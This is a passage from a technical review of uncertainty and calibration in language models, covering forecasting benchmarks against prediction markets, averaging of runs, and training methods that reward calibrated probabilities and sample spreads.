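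The choice affects the fire triangle question, which has one reading and three valid answers. The clarification method would label all of the spread in a model's answers as epistemic, even if the model knows all three components. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that their label departs from the usual definition and is appropriate only if ambiguous wording is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty. Their method can therefore distinguish ignorance from ambiguity in the question, but not from a choice among several correct answers.

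Definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict even within a single approach. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, consider a learner that has ruled out all but two possibilities: that an event is certain and that it is impossible. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement between the remaining possibilities, but close to zero if it depends on how many remain. They also cite experiments on image classifiers in which estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so the supposedly separate estimates carried almost the same information.

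A deeper objection is that the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on what information counts as available. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of a fair die, where all the uncertainty about a roll is aleatoric without further measurements. If someone could measure every relevant physical quantity, the result would be predictable and no aleatoric uncertainty would remain. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) makes the same argument about a coin toss and concludes that the division is clear only within a chosen model of the situation. According to *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), the most common formulas build on earlier work about choosing which experiments to run or which data to collect. In that setting, researchers know what further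 information they could obtain.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves the objection. Suppose the answer to a question depends on a hidden bit that ordinary training data never reveal. All of the uncertainty is epistemic if "epistemic uncertainty" means the mutual information between the answer and the hidden bit, but none of it is epistemic if the term means the part that disappears with more training data. The two definitions therefore can't both hold in general. A single observation of another kind, one that reveals the bit, would remove the uncertainty completely.

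The question about *The Office* is similar, because only the user can say which series they meant. Kirchhof and colleagues point out that a model can reduce this kind of uncertainty if it can ask the user, but not if it must answer immediately. To judge whether a model should have been less uncertain, researchers therefore have to specify whether it could ask the user, look something up, or only rely on its training.

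## Forecasts of real events

Even the best-informed forecaster should be unsure of the result of an election that hasn't happened. Since the early 1990s, weather forecasters have handled this kind of uncertainty by running their models many times and treating the results as a distribution, and some of their checks also work for language models. But language models usually forecast an event by outputting a probability, and every run can give the same probability even when the event is very uncertain.

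### How meteorologists check the spread

A weather ensemble is a set of simulations of the same days, each starting from a slightly different estimate of the current atmosphere. Forecasters choose these estimates to reflect the uncertainty that measurements leave, and many also vary the simulated physics. If it rains in 35 of 50 simulations, the raw forecast is a 70% chance of rain. Forecasters design the spread among simulations to represent uncertainty, but nobody designed a language model's token probabilities to represent uncertainty about elections.

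A rank histogram tests whether the spread of simulated outcomes is right. If a model simulates tomorrow's temperature nine times, the observed temperature can fall below all nine values, above all nine, or in one of the eight gaps between them, which makes ten possible positions. If the observation behaves like one more draw from the same distribution, each position should contain about 10% of observations over many days.

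Suppose the actual temperature varies around the centre of the forecast with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, but the simulations have a standard deviation of only 1 degree. If both follow bell curves, the observation falls below all nine simulations 24% of the time and above all nine another 24%. This makes the histogram U-shaped, the usual sign of an ensemble that is too narrow. But a flat histogram doesn't prove skill, because nine temperatures picked at random from past records for that date would also produce one.

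Spread should also match forecast error. For a reliable ensemble of m members, the average squared error of the ensemble mean is (m + 1)/m times the average variance among the members. The narrow ensemble in the example has a variance of 1, so its average squared error should be 1.11, but it is 4.11. Forecasters also compare days when the spread is small with days when it is large, because a useful ensemble spreads out more when the weather is harder to predict.

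Most questions that language models are asked about events have yes-or-no answers. Ranking the outcome among a model's samples gives little information in these cases, because the outcome ties with many of them, so researchers compare the predicted probabilities with how often the events happen.

### Ten runs that all say 0.7

A model asked in ten fresh conversations how likely a bill is to pass by June might answer 0.68, 0.70, 0.71, 0.69, 0.72, 0.70, 0.68, 0.71, 0.70 and 0.71. If it is asked for a yes or no instead, and always gives the more likely answer, it says yes all ten times. These replies give three different quantities: the stated probability, how much that probability varies between conversations, and the share of yes answers.

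| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Share of yes-or-no samples that say yes | 100% |
| Probability stated in one run | about 0.70 |
| Standard deviation of stated probabilities between runs | 0.013 |

The runs agree closely, yet by the model's own account the bill has a 30% chance of failing. If p is the probability stated in a run and m is the mean over runs, then

m(1 − m) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p between runs.

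Of the total variance of 0.2100, 0.2098 is uncertainty about the bill and only 0.0002 comes from differences between runs. If seven runs had stated a probability of 1 and three had stated 0, the mean would still be 0.70, but all of the variance would come from differences between runs.

When a model states a probability, the number should hardly vary between runs, because it already expresses the uncertainty. A forecaster whose evidence hasn't changed should state the same number every time. Yes-or-no answers can vary more when the share of yes answers is read as the forecast.

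A model's stated probabilities vary between runs. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe a forecasting system from the investment firm Bridgewater in which several agents search the news separately and each state a probability. They attribute the differences between runs to missed information, fixation on a wrong base rate and the randomness of sampling. More consistent forecasts would not necessarily be better calibrated. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) tested how models turn phrases like "unlikely" into numbers and found only a loose relation between consistency and calibration.

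### What averaging gains

Averaging the forecasts from several runs reduces the error this instability causes. For example, two runs might give probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9. If the event happens, their Brier penalties are 0.25 and 0.01, which average 0.13, while the mean forecast of 0.7 has a penalty of 0.09. If the event doesn't happen, the two penalties average 0.53 and the mean forecast's penalty is 0.49, which is again 0.04 lower.

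That saving is the variance of the two forecasts. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, give the general identity, which dates from 1994:

(p̄ − y)² = average of (p − y)² − average of (p − p̄)²,

where p̄ is the mean forecast and y is the outcome, 1 or 0. The squared penalty is convex, meaning that its curve bends upwards, so the penalty at the average forecast lies below the average of the penalties. Because y doesn't appear in the last term, the size of the saving doesn't depend on what happens.

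Alur and colleagues tested averaging runs on ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of questions from prediction markets and public data. The Brier score was 0.1182 for one run per question, 0.1140 for the mean of ten runs, and 0.1138 for the median, so the choice between mean and median hardly mattered. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with GPT-5.1 and web search on ForecastBench questions released between May and July 2026. The ten-run mean lowered the score from 0.152 to 0.142.

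These reductions in Brier score can also be used to estimate how much the runs varied. If V is the variance between runs, the mean of n independent runs has an avoidable penalty of V/n, the same kind of finite-sample penalty that the fair Brier score removes. Averaging ten runs therefore reduces the penalty by nine-tenths of V. This implies that a single run was typically about 7 percentage points from the long-run mean for the AIA system and 11 for GPT-5.1.

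By the same formula, averaging five runs achieves 80% of the possible improvement. Alur and colleagues found this pattern on a harder set of 1,610 prediction-market questions, where the score improved sharply up to five runs and only modestly from five to 15. In Yuan and colleagues' test, even averaging unlimited runs would have lowered the score only to about 0.141. Averaging can't remove the remaining penalty, which comes from chance in the world and from errors that all the runs share.

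In Alur and colleagues' test, a language model asked to weigh the ten forecasts scored 0.1168, worse than their mean, because it gave too much weight to outliers. A supervising model that could search for facts to settle disagreements among the forecasts scored better, at 0.1125, but it also had new evidence, which averaging can't supply.

The evidence is less clear on whether the averaged forecasts are too close to 0.5. Alur and colleagues found that their system's forecasts were, and they corrected this by multiplying the log-odds by √3, which turns 0.70 into 0.81. The correction improved the score of the ten-run mean from 0.1140 to 0.1076. When Yuan and colleagues tried the same formula, their score got about 1.7% worse. The multiplier evidently doesn't help every system, and it would make forecasts worse wherever a model is already overconfident.

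### Does disagreement warn of error?

A spread among forecasts would be more useful if it showed which questions the forecasts were likely to get wrong. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, using 1,614 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket, all resolved between August 2025 and January 2026. They ranked the questions by the variance of the stated probabilities between runs. This variance predicted the Brier penalty better than the models' reported confidence in their forecasts did, but it distinguished poorly among the most uncertain questions.

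Some of that relationship would exist even if disagreement carried no special information. A forecast of 0.05 can't vary much downwards, and a calibrated forecaster's expected penalty there is only 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.05. A forecast of 0.5 has more room to vary, and its expected penalty is 0.25. A stricter test would check whether, among questions with the same mean forecast, those with more disagreement had larger errors.

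*When AI Advisors Agree* (Ramdowar, 2026) makes this stricter kind of comparison on asset price forecasts from iPulse AI, an investment platform with which the author is affiliated. The platform ran versions of Google's Gemini with seven sets of instructions, using each set to predict the return on 232 assets over roughly three months, in four batches. The average forecast missed by 10.3 percentage points in the quarter of cases where the seven forecasts disagreed least, and by 21.1 in the quarter where they disagreed most.

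Disagreement is a weaker warning signal than it appears, because it was higher for volatile assets, which are harder for anyone to predict. Even a forecast of no price change had an average error that rose from 9.9 to 21.2 points across the same groups. Picking the quarter of assets with the lowest past volatility gave an error of 8.0 points, better than picking by agreement, although that advantage disappeared when Ramdowar left out the first batch.

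A weather forecaster might not consider this a failure, since an ensemble is supposed to spread out when prediction is hard. The advisers' disagreement did indicate the likely size of the error, but it didn't identify cases where the advisers knew more than the simple rule, and it was of little use to someone who had past prices.

Disagreement between different companies' models may also be a poor measure of uncertainty, because the models may make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. It concludes that consulting all three is only marginally more informative than consulting one.

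The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it appears. If an error means the forecast minus the outcome, the randomness of the shared outcome makes forecasters' errors correlate even when their mistakes are independent. Suppose two forecasters predict events with a true probability of 0.7 and make independent mistakes with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each forecaster's error has a variance of 0.21 from the outcome plus 0.01 from the mistakes, so their errors have a correlation of 0.21/0.22, or about 0.95. The human range comes from separate research and may not be comparable.

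Aitchison and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the models' probabilities directly. They took three forecasts from each of five models on 113 Metaculus questions from mid-2025, then scored every permitted way of averaging five forecasts. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 made similar predictions. The best combination used two forecasts from a model trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

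Grok 4 ranked only third in individual accuracy, but leaving it out lowered the combined score the most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, since each could substitute for the other. The researchers selected and scored the combinations on the same 113 questions and gave no margins of error, so the exact gains are uncertain.

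Errors can still be larger on questions where models disagree, because these questions are often hard and every forecast may be poor. But if two groups of forecasts have the same average penalty, the identity implies that the mean forecast of the group with more disagreement has a lower penalty.

### Sampled and stated probabilities

A model's forecast of an event can be taken from either the share of its sampled answers that are yes or the probability it states, and there is little direct evidence on which is better. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that evaluators must specify which signal they test, because token probabilities, stated confidence and behaviour such as hedging are not interchangeable.

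Dai and colleagues provide the closest comparison. They had three open models explain their reasoning and then answer "Yes" or "No", and used the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" as the forecast. The table gives the expected calibration error for this method and for stated probabilities.

| Model | One stated probability | Mean of ten stated probabilities | Probability of "Yes" after reasoning |
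|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.119 | 0.099 | 0.265 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.111 | 0.097 | 0.230 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.164 | 0.148 | 0.220 |

Stated probabilities were much more accurate than token probabilities. Llama's token probabilities for "Yes" had a Brier score of 0.265, worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. By the time the model had written its reasons, its answer was usually already fixed, and the token probabilities were close to 0 or 1.

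However, a probability read after one chain of reasoning doesn't capture how answers vary between separately sampled chains. The comparison therefore can't show whether the share of yes answers over many chains would be a worse forecast than a stated probability.

Forecasts read from a model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" can also be accurate after suitable training. Yuan and colleagues gave an open Qwen model the GPT-5.1 forecasts and the reasoning behind them, trained it partly on the Brier score, and read its probabilities with reasoning switched off. Its Brier score was 0.138, better than the 0.152 of the original forecasts.

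*Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) compared the probabilities a model states with the share of its samples that choose each option, but on mazes rather than real events. Two copies of a model each saw half of a maze and exchanged probabilities for the next move. For GPT-4.1-mini, shares over ten samples were better calibrated than stated probabilities and led to more solved mazes. For GPT-5.4-nano, the shares were more overconfident than the stated probabilities and gave no advantage. Neither method was reliably better, and the results may not carry over to real events because a maze has a correct move that more information would reveal.

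### Recent results on dated questions

Dai and colleagues directly measured calibration on recent events. Claude Sonnet 4's stated probabilities had an expected calibration error of about 10 percentage points, compared with 5.5 for the human crowd. The Brier scores were further apart, at 0.146 and 0.061. The models were generally overconfident, the opposite of the hedging that Alur and colleagues reported. The crowd could follow the news while a question was open, so its lead doesn't reflect judgement alone.

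Search can close much of that gap. In a live test in August 2025, Alur and colleagues' system scored 0.100 on 64 prediction-market questions that soon resolved, compared with 0.111 for the market and 0.361 for the same system without search. The sample was too small to distinguish the system from the market. On the larger set of 1,610 past questions, the market did better, scoring 0.111 to the system's 0.126. A weighted mix of the two scored 0.106, so the system had some information that the market price did not reflect.

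The market still outperforms the models in more recent tests. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed 230 Polymarket events from March to May 2026, giving 12 models access only to news from before each forecast date. Their Brier score sums the squared errors over all the options, so it runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.546, compared with 0.498 for the market and 0.771 for equal probabilities for all options.

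When the models in the replay started afresh at each date, the most accurate one did not give the best probabilities. The outcome GPT-5.5 rated most likely was right 57.7% of the time, the highest rate, but GPT-5.6 Sol had a better Brier score with an accuracy of 56.4%. Training can widen this difference. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025), by Chandak, Goel and colleagues, found that rewarding accuracy alone harmed the calibration of forecasts.

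*ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) collected search results every two days for 150 questions that were open from 14 September 2026, then showed the saved results to models after the outcomes were known. All the models scored worse than the market. Switching the search service changed a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between the models. A poor forecast may therefore be due to the articles a model saw rather than its ability to judge them.

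Saving search results at the time of the forecast matters because later searches can reveal the answer. When Tao and colleagues repeated the searches after the events, with date filters on, the results made the outcome nearly explicit for up to 92% of questions. Alur and colleagues estimated that only about 1.65% of their search results leaked later information, and removing every suspicious result barely changed their score. The first figure counts questions and the second counts individual results, but they are still a reason to trust live or saved searches more than searches run after the events.

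Scores from different tests can't be compared directly because the questions differ in difficulty. Tao and colleagues excluded questions on which the market's probability was already below 10% or above 90%, and the market's own initial forecasts scored 0.215. The crowd in Dai and colleagues' data scored 0.061, mostly because those questions were much easier for people following them.

### One outcome per event

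Real events have an advantage over trivia as a test of calibration, because a model can't have memorised the outcome of an event that happened after its training. Every forecaster also faces some uncertainty that can't be removed, so a model that always gives 100% to the outcome it rates most likely will eventually be wrong.

But each event happens only once, so researchers have to check calibration by pooling questions with similar forecasts, and they need many of them. Even if a perfectly calibrated forecaster had given all 64 questions in the August 2025 test a forecast of 70%, the share of events that happened would fall anywhere between 59% and 81% in 95% of such tests.

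Related questions reduce the effective sample size further. Yuan and colleagues' test set includes versions of the same question with different deadlines. Ramdowar's four batches cover overlapping months, and one market shock in those months could affect hundreds of forecasts. Tao and colleagues kept at most one question per event for this reason.

Drawing more samples doesn't help with either problem, because all the runs rely on the same training and probably on much the same news. If the runs average 0.7 for the bill when a better-informed forecaster would say 0.4, more runs will repeat the error.

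Comparing a model with a better forecaster on the same questions can reveal such errors. In Ye and colleagues' study, the market beat the best model by 0.048. Randomness in the events can't explain a lasting gap like this, because both were scored on the same outcomes. However, the market may have had information that was missing from the models' news archive, so the gap could reflect the evidence available to the models as well as how they used it.

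## Training experiments that reward an honest spread

Rewarding a model only for correct answers does not train it to express uncertainty. Researchers have tried to change this by scoring the probability the model states after its answer, a list of possible answers with a probability for each, or the spread of its samples. Success with one does not guarantee success with the others, because a model can state an accurate probability and still give the same answer in every sample.

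### Rewarding an honest probability

Damani and colleagues train a model to reason, give an answer and then state the probability q that the answer is right. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The reward is correctness minus a Brier penalty,

c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is

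p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)².

The best q for any given answer is therefore p, the chance that the answer is right. A model that states p earns p² on average, which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. Suppose A has a 70% chance of being right and B has 30%. On average, a model earns 0.49 for answering A and stating 70%, 0.45 for answering A and stating 90%, and 0.09 for answering B and stating 30%.

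The correctness term is necessary because a model can be perfectly calibrated about a deliberate mistake. Under the Brier penalty alone, answering A with an honest confidence of 70% receives an average penalty of 0.21, while an absurd answer with a stated probability of 0 receives none. Even with the correctness term, replacing the Brier penalty with a logarithmic one makes a deliberate error earn more than an honest attempt whenever the attempt has less than about a 65% chance of success. Doubling the Brier penalty does the same when that chance is below 50%. Tan and colleagues worked out which confidence rewards a model can game in this way, and report that such errors did appear when they trained models with gameable rewards on practical datasets.

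Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where each answer depends on facts from two paragraphs. They removed none, one or both of these paragraphs from equal shares of the questions, so many could no longer be answered with certainty from the text. They then tested the model on new HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
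|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus a second model that rates the answers | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Adding the Brier penalty cut the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by about one point. The comparison somewhat overstates RLCR's advantage, because the correctness-only model was not trained to state probabilities. Its calibration error equals its error rate, so it must have stated close to 100% almost every time. The second model, a stricter comparison, came close to RLCR on both sets of questions, but it requires training and running two large models.

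Much of RLCR's improvement came from getting its average confidence right. A model that was right 62.1% of the time and gave 62.1% as its confidence on every answer would have a Brier score of 0.24, and RLCR scored 0.21. But RLCR's stated probabilities also separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.50 for the correctness-only model.

RLCR also prompts the model to discuss its uncertainty before stating its confidence as a number, but the reward improved calibration more than the prompt did. Adding the discussion to the model rewarded only for correctness lowered its calibration error from 0.37 to 0.34, while RLCR without the discussion reached 0.09.

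### Rewarding a list of answers

When a model gives one answer with 70% confidence, the reader can't tell which other answers it considers possible. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, extended RLCR to lists with Multi-Answer RL, which asks the model for three different answers in one reply, with a probability for each. The model earns a point for every answer that is in the answer key, minus the average squared error of its three probabilities. For an underweight patient with a fever who was coughing up blood, one reply gave tuberculosis 0.40, pneumonia 0.30 and bronchitis 0.30.

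The researchers trained Qwen3-8B separately on three tasks: diagnosis from a short description, where several conditions could count as correct; HotpotQA questions with one or both of the necessary paragraphs missing; and short programming problems with many correct solutions. The table compares three samples from a model trained by ordinary RLCR with one list of three answers from a model trained to produce lists.

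| Task | Correct answers per set of three | Accuracy of top answer | Calibration error of top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.65 → 0.77 | 55% → 43% | 0.02 → 0.01 |
| Incomplete questions | 0.22 → 0.27 | 17% → 19% | 0.13 → 0.31 |
| Programming | 0.89 → 1.38 | 27% → 48% | 0.53 → 0.37 |

Repeated answers evidently count once in the first column, because three samples that are each right 55% of the time would otherwise average 1.65 correct answers. The lists also used a third to a half as many tokens as three separate replies.

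On diagnosis, the lists contained more correct conditions, but the first condition listed was right less often than a single-answer model's reply. The same happened without the confidence reward, where accuracy fell from 50% to 42%. One possible reason is that the reward does not depend on the order of the three diagnoses, so training does not favour putting the best one first. On programming, accuracy rose sharply, but part of that gain came from the prompt. The untrained model already reached 37% when Puri and colleagues asked it for three programs.

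List training made the probabilities worse on the incomplete questions. The model's three probabilities tended to add up to 1, although fewer than 30% of its lists contained the right answer. Their total should have averaged below 0.3, leaving the rest for answers not on the list.

### Rewarding the samples themselves

Under RLCR, the best policy still gives the most likely answer every time. For answers to vary in the right proportions, the reward for an answer has to fall as it becomes more common among the samples.

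Let p(a) be the model's probability of giving answer a to a question, and let y(a) be 1 if a is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier penalty for the whole answer distribution is Σ [p(a) − y(a)]². Suppose each sampled answer earns its correctness minus its own probability, y(a) − p(a). Reinforcement learning then changes the model's weights, on average, in the direction

Σ p(a) [y(a) − p(a)] ∇ln p(a) = Σ [y(a) − p(a)] ∇p(a),

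where ∇ is the gradient, the rate of change with respect to each weight. The right-hand side is −½ times the gradient of the Brier penalty. Training with this reward therefore lowers a proper score, even though it marks one sampled answer at a time.

Suppose a model cannot tell certain questions apart, and A is the right answer to 70% of them and B to 30%. If the model answers A 90% of the time, the average reward is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 for A and 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 for B, so training shifts probability to B. When the model answers A 70% of the time, both average rewards are zero and the shift stops. A reward for correctness alone would keep raising the probability of A.

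The software has to treat p(a) in the reward as a fixed number. If it also changed the weights to shrink the deduction, it would penalize common answers twice as strongly, and the model would settle on answering A 60% of the time.

When there are only a few options, developers can avoid sampling. In *Narrow Decision Models*, Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) propose small models that output a probability for every option and are trained directly on a proper scoring rule. They note that this has the same optimum as the corresponding reinforcement learning but avoids its noise. If a model reasons before answering, though, developers can't read off p(a), its probability of giving answer a, because p(a) is a sum over every chain of reasoning the model might write. In practice, they can use the share of other samples that gave the same answer instead.

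### A worked group of samples

Arabi and colleagues use that substitute to train a model to follow a distribution stated in its prompt. If t(a) is the target probability of answer a, a sample that gives a earns

2 [t(a) − share of the other samples that gave a].

They call this the witness advantage, after a statistical function that shows where two distributions differ. If the target put all its probability on the right answer, the formula would give twice the correctness-minus-probability reward, with the answer's share of the samples in place of p(a).

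In an example from Arabi and colleagues, a prompt asks for red with probability 0.5, blue with 0.3 and green with 0.2. Of six samples, three are red, one is blue, one is green and one is invalid. The last column shows each reward minus the group's average, which GRPO subtracts before it updates the model.

| Sample | Target | Share of the other five | Reward | Reward minus group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
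| Red (each of three) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 | −0.07 |
| Blue | 0.3 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Green | 0.2 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Invalid | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.27 |

The update makes blue and green more likely and the invalid reply less likely. The update from a single group is noisy, but the average update over many groups moves the model towards the target.

The seemingly simpler method of giving every sample the whole group's score teaches the model nothing, because subtracting the group's average leaves zero for every sample. These six samples, for example, have a total variation distance of 0.17 from the target, so each would score −0.17, and the average would also be −0.17. To get around this, Arabi and colleagues split 256 samples into four groups and compared the groups' scores. That produced a signal, but it still rewarded overused and underused answers within a group equally. The median distance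 on most of the training targets started and finished at 0.55.

Subtracting the average also slightly favours concentrated answers. With 64 samples per group, as in the experiments, the resulting error is at most 0.016 in total variation distance. With only two samples, the shares cancel out of the comparison and the best policy is to give the most probable answer every time.

The experiments used the small Qwen model that had failed the earlier sampling tests. Training cut the median distance, with the same correction for chance error, from 0.48 to 0.10 on most of its training targets. On five families of distributions not used in training, the distance fell from 0.59 to 0.38.

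Supervised training on the target probabilities reached 0.41 on the new families, but accuracy on MMLU fell from 58% to 48%, and the score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 51% to 28%. With the witness advantage, both scores stayed within measurement error of their original values. When Arabi and colleagues used the witness advantage on survey answers and draws from urns instead, MMLU accuracy fell by 2.1 points.

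### Numeric predictions

A similar method works for quantities that the model has to estimate. *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2026) trained models to predict how fast a program runs, how much memory it uses, and chemical properties such as solubility. Groups of predictions were scored with the continuous ranked probability score, which rewards both accuracy and spread. Each prediction's reward was the difference it made to its group's score.

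In their example, the true value is 5 and the model predicts 3, 4 and 8. A reward based on squared error penalizes the 8 most, giving it −9, compared with −4 for the 3 and −1 for the 4. The group score credits the 8 because, without it, both remaining predictions would be too low. The 4 and the 8 each improve the score by 0.36, while the 3 improves it by only 0.11 because it largely duplicates the 4.

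The formula has the small-sample bias that fair scores remove. With the 12 samples used in training, it gives spread only 11/12 of the weight that an unbiased score would, so the method still slightly favours narrow predictions.

A calibrated 90% interval should contain the true value 90% of the time. Averaged over five datasets, the intervals missed that rate by 3 percentage points, compared with 15 after supervised fine-tuning and 42 after training on squared error. Park and colleagues had first rescaled every method's spread by the same procedure, so the result shows that the samples spread out more on the right questions, but not that the raw spread was the right size.

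The training did not reduce accuracy, as the rank correlation between predicted and actual running times was 0.66, compared with 0.61 for supervised fine-tuning. Simply rewarding variety, by adding an entropy bonus to the squared-error reward, lowered that correlation from 0.60 to 0.52. The main experiments don't measure whether the training affected other abilities.

### Learning from examples of random draws

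Developers can also teach a model to vary its answers by fine-tuning it on distributions, without any reward. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 models with 0.6 billion to 27 billion parameters this way. Each training prompt was a request for one random number from a named mathematical distribution. They used 24 families of distributions for training and held back 12 others for testing.

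One version of Calibration Fine-Tuning trains the model on random draws, and the other trains it on the correct probability of each next token. For example, suppose the valid outputs are 12, 15 and 20, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and each digit is a token. The first digit should be 1 with probability 0.8. After a 1, the next digit should be 2 with probability 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. Both versions reduced sampling error by a median factor of two to four.

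The training also made answers to ordinary requests more varied. When Baldelli and colleagues asked for random items such as names, cities and foods, the share of Qwen3-14B's samples that were distinct rose from 11% before training to 49% after training on token probabilities. The share rose significantly in eight of the 12 models.

The clearest decline was in arithmetic, where scores on a short version of GSM8K fell substantially. Average scores over five short benchmarks fell in most of the models, though some of the larger ones improved. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B dropped from 0.46 to 0.33 when trained on token probabilities. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on short answers without reasoning may have made the models less likely to work through a problem.

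In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) used much more varied data from more than 90 tasks, including individual people's survey answers, poems in a given form and draws from random distributions. Each training example describes a task and then lists many inputs and outputs in random order, and the model learns to predict only the outputs. Before the first output, the model has to spread its probability over everything the description allows. After seeing several, it can narrow its predictions to fit that person or process.

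The Spectrum Tuning experiments trained base models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families and tested them on tasks from separate sources. In 21 comparisons of how closely the models' probabilities matched a target distribution, Spectrum Tuning beat the base model in ten, tied in ten and lost in one. It also had the lowest calibration error in nine of 15 comparisons with the base and ordinary tuned models. Its average error was 0.03, compared with 0.04 for the base models and 0.15 for the ordinary tuned models.

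Most of the benefit thus comes from avoiding the damage from ordinary tuning, but the method can also repair that damage. When Sorensen and colleagues applied it to models that had already had ordinary tuning, the average divergence from the target distributions fell from 0.228 to 0.069, the same value they reached when starting from base models.

On standard benchmarks of general ability, the resulting models performed about as well as the base models and generally worse than the ordinary tuned ones.

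### Does practice with dice help with facts?

These experiments do not show that learning to imitate dice improves calibration about facts. Baldelli and colleagues explicitly define "calibration" as matching a target distribution, not expressing uncertainty from lack of knowledge. Their benchmarks include factual questions but score the model's most likely answer. Those scores don't measure how often the model would give other answers, or whether it would give them on the right questions.

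The skill also may not transfer to factual questions, because nothing in such a question shows whether the model knows the answer. Training that makes answers to "name a random city" more varied could also make answers about capital cities more varied, including ones the model knows.

Arabi and colleagues come somewhat closer in a test that removed the stated probabilities from the prompts, so the model had to infer them from the balls in an urn or from a survey respondent's country. Training with stated probabilities still removed 56% to 69% of the error. The survey version requires knowledge that isn't in the prompt, but that knowledge is about how much other people disagree, not how likely the model is to be wrong.

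Most of Sorensen and colleagues' calibration tests also concern people's choices, such as answers to the World Values Survey. Park and colleagues provide evidence about quantities with a single true value, but they trained on true values rather than on dice rolls.

### Should samples carry doubt at all?

RLCR is the strongest experimental support for Wagner and Abend's view that a model should commit to its best answer and state its doubt separately. The RLCR model lost about one point of accuracy on HotpotQA, but it stated a probability that a reader can use after a single reply. When people read only one reply, honest sampling lowers accuracy more, from 70% to 58% in the example with A and B. The reader would also need dozens of samples to estimate a probability that the model could have stated.

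A stated probability of 60% doesn't tell a doctor which other diagnosis to test for. Samples can show the alternatives, but they may not if training has made the model repeat the same answer. On the diagnosis task, Puri and colleagues took 30 answers from a model trained on correctness alone and 30 from one trained to write lists. Neither model was trained with the confidence reward. The first set contained about four different diagnoses on average, and the second contained about eight, with more of them correct.

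Separately stated probabilities can also be inconsistent with one another, whereas the shares of samples that give each answer always add up to 1. When Damani and colleagues collected several mutually exclusive answers to the same question, RLCR's probabilities for them added up to about 1 on HotpotQA but often to more than 1 on other datasets.

The best evidence for training a model's samples to reflect its uncertainty comes from Park and colleagues, whose models became both better calibrated and more accurate. They avoided the usual trade-off between the two because their final prediction was the average of 32 samples. Averaging is useful for numerical predictions because errors in opposite directions offset each other, but it doesn't work for text answers such as "Paris" and "Lyon".

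For a factual question where one reader sees one reply, the evidence therefore favours giving a single answer and stating its probability. When someone will pool many replies, as in a simulated survey or a numerical forecast, the replies themselves need to vary in the right proportions, and adding a written probability to each one does not replace that variation. None of these experiments trained the same model both ways and compared the results on the same factual questions, so the size of the trade-off on such questions has not been measured.

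Damani and colleagues combined sampling with stated probabilities by drawing several answers from an RLCR model and weighting each vote by the probability stated with it. This was more accurate than either an ordinary majority vote or taking the answer with the highest stated probability. The weights can only change the result when the samples disagree, so a model that always repeats its best answer would gain nothing from them.

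## Measuring justified and unjustified confidence separately

When tuning makes a model's answers less varied, the model may have learned more, become overconfident, or both. Entropy cannot show which. With an answer key, researchers can split a proper score into one part for calibration and another for how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

### Splitting the Brier score

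Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, credit the standard split of the Brier score to a 1973 paper by the meteorologist Allan Murphy. It starts by sorting questions into groups according to the model's confidence in its answer. Let qₖ be the confidence in group k, aₖ the share of that group's answers that are right, wₖ the group's share of all questions, and a the overall accuracy. Then

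Brier score = a(1 − a) − Σ wₖ(aₖ − a)² + Σ wₖ(qₖ − aₖ)².

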